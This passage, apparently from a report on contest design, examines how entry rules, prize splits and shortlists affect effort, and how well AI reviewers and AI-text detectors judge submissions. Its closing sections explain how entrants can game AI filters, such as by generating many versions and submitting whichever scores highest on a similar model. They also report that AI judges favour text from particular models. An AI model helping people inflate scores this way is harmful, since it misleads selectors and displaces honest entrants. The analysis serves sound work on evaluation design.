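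Some problems call for trial and error, such as testing many compounds to find one that works. Entrants run experiments and submit their best result. If every experiment is equally likely to produce the best result, an entrant's chance of winning is their share of the experiments, as in Tullock's raffle. As more entrants join, each runs fewer experiments, but the total rises. Terwiesch and Xu therefore find that an organizer who cares only about the best result should always let everyone in.

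But the gain soon becomes tiny. In the table above, going from ten entrants to 100 would pay for 10% more experiments, which in Terwiesch and Xu's model improves the best result by about 7% of the standard deviation of a single experiment. They can still recommend free entry because the organizer in their model pays nothing for judging.

In other contests, such as one for a logo, entrants can't predict what the organizer will like. Luck then matters more and effort less, so entrants spend less on competing and keep more of the prize as profit, which attracts others. Let θ measure how strongly effort improves an entry and μ the spread of luck, with μ larger than θ. The number who enter is roughly

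n ≈ (V/c)(1 − θ/μ)

If μ is twice θ and the prize is 10,000, about 50 people enter when entering costs 100, and about 5,000 when it costs 1. This is a 100-fold increase, compared with a tenfold increase in the raffle for the same fall in cost. Contests decided by taste may therefore see the largest growth in entries when entering becomes cheaper.

Terwiesch and Xu find that free entry is best here too if the organizer cares only about the top submission. For routine engineering work, where entrants' expertise decides the outcome, effort falls faster as more people enter, and free entry helps only if expertise varies enough among them. An organizer who wants high average quality should restrict entry for all of these problems.

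Their result for logos assumes that luck can improve the winning entry, because an entry that happens to match the organizer's taste is a better logo for the organizer. If the luck comes from judging errors instead, entrants still respond by working less, but a lucky winner is no better than anyone else. The winner's quality then depends only on how hard each entrant worked, which, by the same equations, is highest with two entrants.

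Judging errors also discourage effort directly. In these equations, doubling the spread of the noise halves effort. If a fixed number of judging hours has to cover 40 entries instead of ten, the variance of the noise quadruples and its spread doubles. Total effort then falls by almost half, whereas it would have risen by 8% if each entry were judged as carefully as before.

### What happened on TopCoder

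Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, a site where programmers had 75 minutes to solve a set of problems and software scored their answers. The site split each event's entrants into groups of at most 20, partly to avoid discouraging them with a larger field. Groups worked on the same problems but varied in size, mostly between 15 and 20, in part because some people who signed up didn't appear. This let the researchers compare 9,661 contests on 645 problems, adjusting for entrants' skill ratings.

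| Effect of one more rival | On the average score | On the top score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems from one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Five more rivals lowered the average score, which was about 283, by about 8%. The top score fell by only 0.9, which could be due to chance. This fits the theory that a larger field reduces everyone's effort but gives the group more chances at an excellent answer.

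The kind of problem made a large difference. Problems from a single field usually had a standard solution. One asked how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length from the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 answers were correct. A problem about passing and shooting in basketball, by contrast, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. When nobody knows which approach will work, an extra person may try one that the others missed. The gain of 2.2 points may be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant.

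The extra rivals in these contests were skilled programmers from the site's top division, so each added a serious attempt. A weak AI-generated paper sent to a flooded journal adds much less. It could still discourage strong entrants if the judging is noisy enough for it to beat them, but they would have no reason to worry about it if the judging were accurate.

Scoring also took no human time. Boudreau and colleagues recount that Florence invited designs for its cathedral dome in 1418, received more than a dozen, and deliberated for over a year. The Netflix Prize, a contest launched in 2006 to improve film recommendations, had 5,169 individuals and teams. It was manageable with that many because a computer compared their predictions with real ratings.

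### One prize or several

Entrants work for the difference in prizes between one rank and the next. A prize for last place, for example, makes everyone work less because they lose less by finishing last. If the total prize money stays the same, adding a second prize gives people a reason to finish second instead of third, but it reduces the reward for finishing first instead of second.

Moldovanu and Sela showed in 2001 that a single prize produces the most total effort when entrants differ in ability and each additional unit of work costs them the same. A formula proved by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, shows how much is at stake. If the organizer divides the money equally among the top l entrants,

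expected total performance = prize money × expected ability of the entrant ranked l + 1

With one prize, the second-ablest entrant's ability determines total performance, much as the price in an auction depends on when the second-highest bidder drops out. Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With nine entrants, the second-ablest averages 0.8 and the third-ablest 0.7, so splitting the money into two prizes lowers total performance by an eighth. With 99 entrants, the averages are 0.98 and 0.97, so splitting the money lowers total performance by only about 1%.

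Several prizes can work better than one if entrants dislike risk and differ in ability. Funders and universities also have many places to fill. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) studies very large contests in which a fixed share of entrants win equal prizes. It finds that when judging is accurate, the organizer gets the most total effort by setting a standard and drawing the winners at random from those who meet it.

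Suppose a quarter of applicants can win a grant worth 100, and x units of effort cost x². If the grants go to the best quarter, competition drives a quarter of applicants up to 10 units, where the cost equals the prize, and the rest stay out, so average effort is 2.5 units. If everyone who reaches 5 units instead gets a one-in-four chance of a grant, the expected prize of 25 just covers the cost, so all applicants take part and average effort is 5 units.

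If judging is noisy enough, the grants should go to the top scorers rather than be assigned by lottery, because noise has already weakened the reward for effort and a lottery would weaken it further. More noise can also reduce total effort, even under the best prize rule. Funders have adopted lotteries because they can't reliably rank good proposals, but a lottery makes most sense as a way to increase effort when the rankings are reliable.

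The total is higher under the lottery because people enter who would otherwise have stayed out. In the example, four times as many people submit serious proposals, but the model includes no cost for judging them. A funder short of reviewers might prefer the rule under which only a quarter as many people apply.

### Why two finalists can beat an open field

An organizer can also limit how many people compete after seeing who registers. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the organizer admits the few most able registrants and announces the ability of the best person left out. The finalists do the work only after that, and the best performance wins. More able people need less effort for the same performance.

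Liu and colleagues prove that when the pool is large, the organizer maximizes the top performance by admitting two finalists and giving all the money to the winner. That performance is 4/3 of what the best open contest would produce. Total performance is the same regardless of the number of finalists.

To see why, suppose the prize is worth 100 hours of work to a very able person. In a large pool, all the finalists are close to that level, so none has much of an advantage and competition uses up the whole prize. Together they work 100 hours on average. With two finalists, someone who only just qualified does almost nothing, someone at the very top does almost 100 hours, and every amount in between is equally likely. The harder-working of the two averages 67 hours and the other 33. With m finalists, the hardest-working one averages

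100 × m/(2m − 1) hours

The work in the winning entry is 60 hours with three finalists and approaches 50 in a large open field, where losing entrants do the other 50. A shortlist doesn't increase the total work, but it concentrates more of it in the winning entry.

The proof covers large pools, but in simulations with three common distributions of ability, the gain was already close to a third with eight people. Liu and colleagues also tried a pool in which 99% of people had very little ability and 1% were excellent, much like one made up mostly of weak entries. At some pool sizes, three or four finalists did better than two. With only two, the announced cut-off sometimes belongs to a third excellent person, so the finalists know they face a strong rival. The top finalist can then work less than when the rival's strength is uncertain.

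*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier claimed much larger gains from a shortlist with no announced cut-off, with total effort growing in proportion to the number of people who register. That can't be right if entrants are free to do nothing, because on average they would never collectively put in more effort than the prize is worth, and a shortlist doesn't change the prize. The 2026 paper notes that earlier shortlisting models often don't guarantee that a stable outcome exists.

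### Assumptions that cheap entries strain

The gain from a shortlist depends on choosing the finalists before they do the work. An architecture competition can do this by inviting two firms to develop full designs, and a funder can ask for short outlines first. A journal that desk-rejects finished papers saves its reviewers' time, but by then the authors have already decided how hard to work.

The organizer also has to rank everyone who registers. Liu and colleagues have in mind sites such as Kaggle, where past results are public and quick to check. Without such records, the organizer in the running example would still have only 24 minutes for each applicant, and would need more time to judge the final. If AI has made outlines and application letters look alike, they are a poor substitute for records.

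Liu and colleagues have no proof for a less reliable ranking, but they tested one by simulation. They scored each person as 0.6 times true ability plus 0.4 times random noise drawn from the same distribution, then admitted the two highest scorers. The two-person final still beat the open contest for all three distributions of ability, and did almost as well as with a perfect ranking.

They describe this noise as relatively large, but its variance is only 0.44 times the variance in ability. For the conference reviewers whose scores correlated at 0.264, the noise variance was 2.8 times as large as the variance in what they were judging. The simulated ranking is therefore about as reliable as an average of six of those reviews.

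Noisier rankings could reverse the result. In one of the three distributions, the exponential, a few people are far abler than the rest. If the noise is also exponential, with as much variance as the reviewers' scores, the highest scores mostly reflect extreme luck. The finalists would then average at most about 2.5 times the ability of a typical registrant, however many people registered, while the ablest of 1,000 registrants would average 7.5 times. With a large enough pool, an open contest would do better, provided that the organizer could still judge every entry accurately.

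All the shortlisting results assume accurate judging of the final work. This is at least feasible with two finalists, because the organizer can spend all the remaining hours on them.

Terwiesch and Xu also assume that entrants check their own work. In their trial-and-error contests, someone who runs 50 experiments submits only the best one. When checking takes effort and submitting takes almost none, an entrant may prefer to send all 50 and let the judges find the best. The judges then have 50 times as much to read from that entrant, for the same number of experiments.

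In these models, greater effort produces more of something the organizer wants. In Liu and colleagues' model, an AI tool that made everyone ten times as productive would raise the winning performance tenfold, with no limit on how good an entry can get. If judges partly reward presentation, some of that increase is only polish, and a two-person final would concentrate the polish too. Abler people also produce more for the same effort in these models, but that advantage shrinks if AI does most of the work for everyone. Valvassori Bolgè, who cites a 60% rise in applications for one of the European Research Council's main grants, says that AI might bring the cost of effort close to zero and that such contests need a different model.

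## How well AI filters judge honest entries

An organizer with too many entries can use an *AI filter*, an AI system that scores, ranks or removes entries before or instead of human judges. The filter might check that entries follow the rules, check that the work is valid, or rank entries by merit, and it can be good at one of these tasks but poor at another. Authors can raise an AI reviewer's score by rewriting a paper for it, so tests on papers written without a filter in mind measure the filter's best-case accuracy.

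Rule checks have the least published evidence. Baumann and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review, but that conferences rarely disclose such screening. Many of these checks don't need AI. Ordinary software can count pages, for example. When the rule is clear, an entrant can easily point out a mistake.

### Finding errors in papers

Proof checkers and test suites can settle some questions of validity, but the rest require reading the paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested how many errors AI reviewers find. They planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints posted in April and July 2026. Some errors were subtle, such as a number in the abstract that differed from the text in the second decimal place, and others were blatant, such as percentages that added up to more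 than 100. The reviewers received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions.

| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

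The choice of model mattered most, and good instructions helped the weaker models catch up. Errors in describing cited papers were the hardest to find. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 18% of them. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, caught 47% because it has to open the cited papers, while a coding agent with access to the same papers never fetched any.

Most systems raised few false alarms. Apart from two small specialized models, fewer than 9% of each system's criticisms of the unaltered astrophysics papers were clearly wrong. On machine learning papers, the figure reached 23% for one model given detailed instructions. Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. Other AI models did most of this grading, and a human checked the detection results for only one paper.

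However, a system that makes few false criticisms is a good filter only if it can also recognize which flaws are serious. Skepthical raised 106 criticisms of the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three of the 106 were clearly wrong. Real papers have plenty of flaws, so a filter that rejected every paper with a flaw would reject almost everything.

Bichler and Gopal describe a discouraging test of this from 2026. Over twelve weeks, 936 autonomous AI agents produced 936 studies and founded their own journal. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. If a flag meant rejection, they would pass 6 of 16 good papers and 5 of 16 bad ones, so T/F would be 1.2, compared with 8 for the careful judge in the running example. In the example's second pool, these referees would raise precision from 4% to just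 under 5%. With so few papers, their true accuracy could be much better, or no better than chance.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest live trial of AI reviewing took place at the AAAI-26 conference in autumn 2025. The conference gave each of 22,977 papers at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review, which contained no score or recommendation (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system examined each paper in five stages, from the framing of the problem to the importance of the result, then criticized and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

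In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and chairs rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They did worse on overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

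Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, while the same kind of model given a single prompt found 43%. The system caught 76% of correctness errors but only 45% of errors concerning a paper's significance. This matches the most common complaint in the written comments, that AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and importance. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a similar result for student projects, where AI reviewers reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

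The benchmark did not measure false alarms, so it can't show how many sound papers the system would have rejected if the conference had used it as a filter.

### Good criticism and good rankings

AI reviewers can criticize papers better than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, significant and well supported, while each paper's top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. They were limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged about nine, so they had less room for weak ones.

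In October 2026, King and Worthington had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, review 124 papers that well-paid experts had also reviewed. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, and GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred them on every criterion. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. But the human reviewers were told to help authors revise, not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, and a reviewer who gives excellent advice may still be poor at picking the best papers.

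Baumann and colleagues examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and at least one review that a detector had classed as fully AI-generated. They measured how well the average human score and the average AI score each predicted acceptance, using the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores.

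If scores are normally distributed, a cutoff that passes 80% of the accepted papers would also pass about 32% of the rejected ones with human scores and about 52% with AI scores.

This comparison favours the human scores because they helped determine the decisions they are supposed to predict. The AI scores did too, since reviewers had submitted them as official reviews, but there were fewer of them. Suppose a paper has three human reviews and one AI review, all equally informative, and the conference follows the average of the four scores. If any two scores correlate at 0.18, the human average will correlate with the overall average at 0.92, and the AI score at only 0.62. So some gap would appear even if the AI scores were just as good. The reviews also date from 2025, and nobody knows which models or prompts the reviewers used.

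Hatzel and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing AI scores with individual human scores on 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review in 2024 and 2025. They tried six models with five prompts each. Scores from GPT-5.4, the strongest model, correlated with human scores at 0.246 on average and 0.381 with the best prompt, compared with 0.264 between two human reviewers. So an AI score seems to be about as informative as one human score, and neither is very informative. This comparison may favor the AI, because Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with the closest human score and chose the best prompt after seeing the results.

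The AI scores also predicted human ratings poorly. On a scale of 1 to 5, the most accurate combination of model and prompt missed the human average by 0.65 points, while guessing 2.5 for every paper missed it by 0.68. These errors matter less for ranking, since a model that scores every paper a point too high still puts them in the right order. Inconsistent scores matter more. When Hatzel and colleagues ran four freely downloadable models three times with the same prompt, 40.5% of papers received at least two different scores. No prompt worked best across the models, so a selector can't rely on one that worked well with a different model.

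### Why more AI reviews add little

Averaging removes less noise from AI scores than from human ones, because AI reviewers share more of their errors. If each of k scores has noise of variance v, and the noise in any two scores correlates at ρ, the average has a noise variance of

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the noise falls to v/k. Otherwise it never falls below ρv, however many scores the journal collects.

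The ICLR data allow a rough estimate of ρ. In the 60-paper test by Baumann and colleagues, scores from AI reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. In a subsample of the conference's reviews, human scores correlated with each other at 0.137.

Suppose human reviewers' errors are independent of one another and of the AI reviewers' errors. Quality then accounts for 0.137 of the variance in human scores and 0.15²/0.137, or about 0.16, of the variance in AI scores. The AI reviewers' agreement is 0.49, so shared error accounts for the remaining 0.33. Error makes up 0.84 of the variance in AI scores, so the correlation between AI reviewers' errors, ρ, is 0.33/0.84, or about 0.39.

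| Reviews averaged | Noise variance relative to quality, human | Noise variance relative to quality, AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 |

By this estimate, one AI review is slightly better than one human review, but an unlimited number of AI reviews are only about as good as three human ones. These figures are very rough because they come from so few papers. With the correlation of 0.18 found across all ICLR reviews, unlimited AI reviews would be worth fewer than two human ones. The estimate also defines quality as only what human reviewers agree on, so a real flaw that AI reviewers all notice and humans miss would be counted as shared error.

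Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. About a quarter of the issues that AI reviewers raised did not appear in any human review. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel can therefore be useful, but adding a second helps much less.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Some selectors try to remove AI-written entries instead of weak ones, but whether AI wrote an entry is a poor guide to its quality. If *Organization Science* had rejected every paper whose abstract scored above 30% on the Pangram detector, it would have removed a quarter of its submissions, by the journal's own counts for the period after ChatGPT's release. Papers that editors considered worth sending to reviewers would have risen only from 52% to 57% of the pool, and the journal would have lost 18% of them. T/F would be 1.2, the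 same as for the referees who flagged flawed and corrected drafts almost equally often.

A selector who bans AI-written text as such risks making false accusations. Suppose the detector Pangram wrongly flags one in 1,000 human texts, a cautious reading of an independent test, and catches 90% of AI texts. If half of 10,000 entries are AI-written, it will flag 4,500 of them and five human ones. If nearly everyone obeys the ban and only 20 entries are AI-written, it will flag 18 of those and about ten human ones, so more than a third of the accusations will be false.

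The error rate may also be higher for kinds of writing that the independent test didn't include. Text that a person drafted and an AI system polished is even harder to classify because it has no single origin.

### Showing AI reviews to human judges

Most journals that use AI would keep humans in charge and give them an AI report to read. At AAAI-26, 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. In a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, cited by Baumann and colleagues, 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews revised them. Neither result shows how much an AI score would change a human reviewer's score. The AAAI reviews had no scores, and people may not notice when something has influenced them.

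Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, model what happens when reviewers do give weight to an AI report. The report can make each reviewer more accurate and save them time, but everyone who reads it takes on the same errors. Suppose m reviewers each give a weight of ω to the AI score and 1 − ω to their own opinion. If human and AI scores have separate, independent errors with variances h and z, the noise variance of the panel's average is

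(1 − ω)² × h/m + ω² × z

More reviewers reduce the human part of the noise but not the AI part.

If three reviewers are each as noisy as the AI, with a noise variance of 3, their average without AI has a noise variance of 1. Each reviewer would be most accurate by giving the AI score a weight of one half, which cuts their own noise variance from 3 to 1.5. But if all three do this, the panel's noise variance is still 1, with 0.25 from the reviewers' own noise and 0.75 from the AI's. A panel of four would be less accurate with the AI than without it, but would look more reliable because the reviewers would agree more often.

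For a panel of three, the best weight for the AI's score is one quarter, which reduces the panel's noise variance to 0.75. Reviewers are unlikely to choose that weight on their own, but an editor can apply it by collecting the three human scores before anyone sees the AI's and then counting the AI as a fourth reviewer.

Bhargava and colleagues want journals to run their own AI reviewer, partly so that journals can measure how accurate it is and how much it leads reviewers to make the same errors. Editors can't measure either of these when reviewers consult AI privately.

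## When an AI filter can be gamed

Once an AI filter decides which entries get through, entrants have a reason to tailor their entries to it. Some will try *gaming* the filter, which means raising an entry's score without raising its quality.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Children from homes with many books tend to succeed, but if parents know the school counts books, they can fill an attic with cheap ones that nobody reads.

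In the model, the selector publishes a rule and each entrant then decides whether to change their entry. An entrant who would otherwise fail makes the easiest change that would let the entry pass, provided acceptance is worth more to them than the effort. Everyone else leaves their entry alone.

Suppose an entry needs 70 points to pass, acceptance is worth ten hours of work, and adding a point without improving the entry takes an hour. Everyone whose entry deserves between 60 and 70 points will then inflate it to 70. The selector can respond by raising the pass mark to 80, which only people whose entries deserve 70 or more will find worth reaching. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that a correction of this kind exactly restores the original decisions if the score is a weighted sum of features and changing those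 features takes everyone the same effort.

But the correction burdens good entrants. An entrant who deserves a score of 72 must now spend eight hours inflating it to get in. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this burden and adds that one group may find a filter easier to game than another does. Subsidizing the disadvantaged group's efforts doesn't always help and can leave everyone worse off.

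### Changes that improve the entry

People sometimes respond to a filter by improving, as when an applicant learns to program because the employer tests programming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can encourage this kind of effort instead of gaming.

Their example is a course with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. Studying raises each mark more slowly, but if the teacher counts both marks equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3, so the student studies.

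If cheating and copying instead add 5 points an hour, the teacher can't fix the problem by changing the weights. The student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some rule can make studying worthwhile only if

(test points from studying / test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying / homework points from copying) ≥ 1

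with all points measured per hour. The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 4/5 in the second. When it is below 1, every rule fails if it never lowers a grade for higher marks.

A selector can benefit from scoring submissions on several measures that all rise with real quality but that someone gaming the filter has to raise one at a time. This advantage disappears if a single AI tool can inflate all the measures at once.

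Many changes that entrants make are partly gaming and partly improvement. Shrivastava and colleagues show that, when the filter scores a single feature, the best pass mark in such cases lies between the mark for honest entries and the mark that assumes pure gaming, or between 70 and 80 in the earlier example. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that entrants just below the mark tend to choose easy manipulation that might fail over harder improvement that is certain to work. If so, gaming will be most common among the borderline entries, which are already the hardest to judge.

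### Equal and unequal inflation

Raising the pass mark works only if everyone can inflate their entry by the same amount. Suppose a report shows the entrant's quality plus some inflation. If everyone adds the same inflation, the ranking doesn't change. If inflation varies between entrants, independently of quality, the ranking gets worse. With a variance of 1 for quality and *v* for inflation, the report's correlation with quality is

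1/√(1 + v)

The last column below assumes that both are normally distributed, and measures quality in standard deviations above the mean.

| Variance of inflation | Correlation with quality | Correlation with inflation | Average quality of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

In the last row the filter still separates people very well, but mostly by their skill at inflating reports. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about AI in general, that it can change what screening sorts people by without destroying the screening. That might suit an employer who wants staff who are good at using AI.

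Inflation in a report has the same effect on the ranking as noise in a judge's score, but adding judges doesn't average it out because they all read the same report.

How well the report tracks quality also depends on who inflates most. When inflation has a variance of 1, the report's correlation with quality is 0.71 if inflation is unrelated to quality, 0.50 if the two correlate at −0.5, and 0.87 if they correlate at +0.5. The cover letter experiment with Dutch students suggests that a negative correlation is realistic, since ChatGPT helped most near the bottom of the quality range.

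All of this assumes that the report still reflects the entrant, which it may not if AI writes the whole thing.

### Why a selector should underuse a score

The amount of inflation depends on how much the score counts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a selector who gives each entrant something in proportion to their report, such as a scholarship or a place in a queue. Let β be the weight on the report. Entrants inflate more when β is higher, so

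report = quality + β × gaming ability

if the general ease of gaming is set to 1. Suppose quality and gaming ability are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the selector subtracts average inflation. The average squared gap between what entrants get and what they deserve is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from giving real differences in quality too little weight, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming.

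| Selector's policy | Weight β | Report's correlation with quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the report | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choose the best fixed weight | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Keep refitting to new data | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Trust the report fully | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

A selector who tested the filter on honest entries would choose a weight of 1, but once entrants adjusted to that weight, the selector would do no better than by ignoring the report. The selector might then re-estimate the weight each time entrants adjust, until the new estimate matches the weight already in use, which happens at 0.68.

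A weight below 0.68 works even better. Since 0.68 is the best weight for the current reports, lowering it slightly barely reduces accuracy, and it makes the next round of reports more honest. But at a weight of 0.59, the reports become reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.74, and the selector has to keep using 0.59 anyway.

Competition makes it harder to discourage gaming by relying less on a score. Frankel and Kartik give the example of banks that use credit scores. A bank that gives the scores less weight than their accuracy justifies puts itself at a disadvantage, because borrowers respond to the whole market and won't stop gaming their scores for one bank. A small employer that buys the same filter as everyone else is in the same position.

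In a contest with a fixed number of places, multiplying every score by 0.59 doesn't change the ranking, so giving the score less weight helps only if the selector has something else to rely on, such as past work. The result also depends on entrants differing in their ability to game the filter. If they all gamed it equally well, the selector could subtract the inflation without losing information.

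### When reports stop helping

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, in which each extra point on the report counts the same. Qian and Yu allow any rule, including lotteries and menus of options. In their model, an employer sees each applicant's record, which applicants can't fake, and a report about hidden qualities, which they can inflate with effort. Qian and Yu prove that as gaming ability becomes more spread out among applicants with the same record, the gain from using reports instead of hiring by the record alone falls to zero under every rule.

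The proof compares two applicants with equal records. Measure gaming ability by how far someone can inflate a report before the effort outweighs the value of the job, and suppose the cost rises with the square of the inflation. If one applicant is better but the other is the abler gamer, the better one's advantage in the chance of being hired is at most

(quality gap / gaming ability gap)²

With a quality gap of 1 and an ability gap of 2, the advantage is at most 25 percentage points. With an ability gap of 10, the advantage is at most one point, because the weaker applicant can easily copy almost anything the better one does.

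A general improvement in AI isn't enough to produce this result. If gaming abilities used to range from 1 to 2 and now range from 100 to 101, the gaps between people haven't changed, but if they now range from 1 to 101, most gaps are large. The damage therefore depends on whether AI tools narrow or widen the gaps in applicants' gaming ability, which nobody has measured directly. Qian and Yu also assume that gaming ability is unrelated to hidden quality among people with the same record, though they acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most.

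Before the gain reaches zero, they recommend two tracks. The employer hires applicants with strong records without asking for a report. Some applicants with weaker records may submit one, but it must meet a very demanding standard, close to the best that the most skilled gamer with the same record could achieve. An applicant with little hidden quality can't meet it even with great gaming ability, while one with more hidden quality and nearly as much gaming ability can. As gaming ability varies more among applicants, this second track fills fewer places but still captures almost all of the gain that any rule could achieve.

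The gain from the second track can be tiny. In one of the paper's examples, hiring by record yields a value of 1.375, and the second track adds about 5/(512*s*), where *s* measures the spread of gaming ability. When *s* is 10, that is an increase of less than 0.1%. The employer also has to know the upper limit of gaming ability, which changes as AI improves. If there is no limit, the second track adds even less.

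The direct track is the more practical half of the advice because it saves applicants effort. An employer who cares only about the quality of its hires has no reason to drop a report that no longer affects whom it picks. Qian and Yu construct a case in which the employer hires the same people it would have hired without the reports, but the effort of producing them offsets almost all the value of the jobs to the people who get them.

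### How much judges can reward presentation

Gaming also takes time away from real work. Bichler and Gopal model authors who divide their effort between substance and presentation. Let κ be the cost of presentation and ρ the extent to which the two compete for the author's time. Suppose a journal's judges add a reward of s_x for each unit of substance and s_y for each unit of presentation. The amount of substantive work then changes in proportion to κs_x − ρs_y, so it rises only if

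s_y / s_x < κ / ρ

The baseline is a platform that checks papers for errors but doesn't judge their importance. When presentation takes a lot of effort, judges can be fairly impressed by it without doing much harm, since authors won't produce much more of it. As κ falls and presentation gets easier, the same reward draws authors further from substance, and the limit on s_y/s_x tightens.

Judges who weight presentation by how well it predicts substance may give it more weight as it becomes easier to produce, because able authors still produce more of it than others. In one example, κ falls from 0.005 to 0.004 while ρ stays at 0.01, which lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the judges' weight from 0.28 to 0.46. Before the change, the journal's authors do more substantive work than those on the platform (0.86 against 0.82 per unit of ability), and afterwards they do less (0.75 against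 0.77). Bichler and Gopal present this as a possibility, not a forecast. It requires that presentation be far easier to produce than substance and that the two compete only weakly.

They conclude, much as Frankel and Kartik do, that committing to ignore presentation becomes more valuable as good presentation becomes easier to produce, although doing so loses some information about authors. A journal could commit to this through a review form that asks about the contribution, its importance and the evidence before asking for an overall recommendation.

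The limit matters less if AI makes polishing effortless. Polishing then takes no time from substance, and ρ falls to zero. Rewarding polish can mislead the judges, but it doesn't reduce work on substance.

Suppose genuine authors' ability averages 1 with a variance of 0.25, their presentation equals their ability, and every junk paper has a presentation of 2. By Bichler and Gopal's formula, polish becomes a bad sign once junk makes up more than a quarter of the pool. This may partly explain why complex writing now predicts rejection among AI-assisted papers.

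### Which filters invite gaming

A filter is easiest to game when it gives weight to features that entrants can change with little effort. In the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, entrants who respond to the filter put all their effort into the feature with the highest weight per unit of effort required. Suppose raising substance by one point takes ten hours and raising presentation by one point takes half an hour. If the filter gives substance 80% of the weight and presentation 20%, an hour spent on substance adds 0.08 to the score and an hour spent on presentation adds 0.4. Entrants would work on substance only if presentation had less than a twentieth of the weight of substance. If AI cuts the half hour to three minutes, presentation would need to have less than a two-hundredth.

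Entrants also do better if they can consult a similar filter, even one that uses a different model from the selector's, and if they can make many attempts. In the small test on ICLR papers described earlier, scores from two different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. Suppose an entrant produces ten versions and sends the one that their own model scores highest. If scores are normally distributed, that version will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the entrant's model. If the same correlations hold between versions, it will score 0.49 × 1.54 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean on the selector's AI filter, but only 0.23 above with a human judge. Versions of one paper probably differ less in substance than separate papers do, so the real gain in quality could be even smaller.

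Some entrants benefit from an AI filter's biases without trying to game it. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI judges prefer writing by particular models regardless of the candidate's quality, so an applicant could score higher just because of the writing tool they chose.

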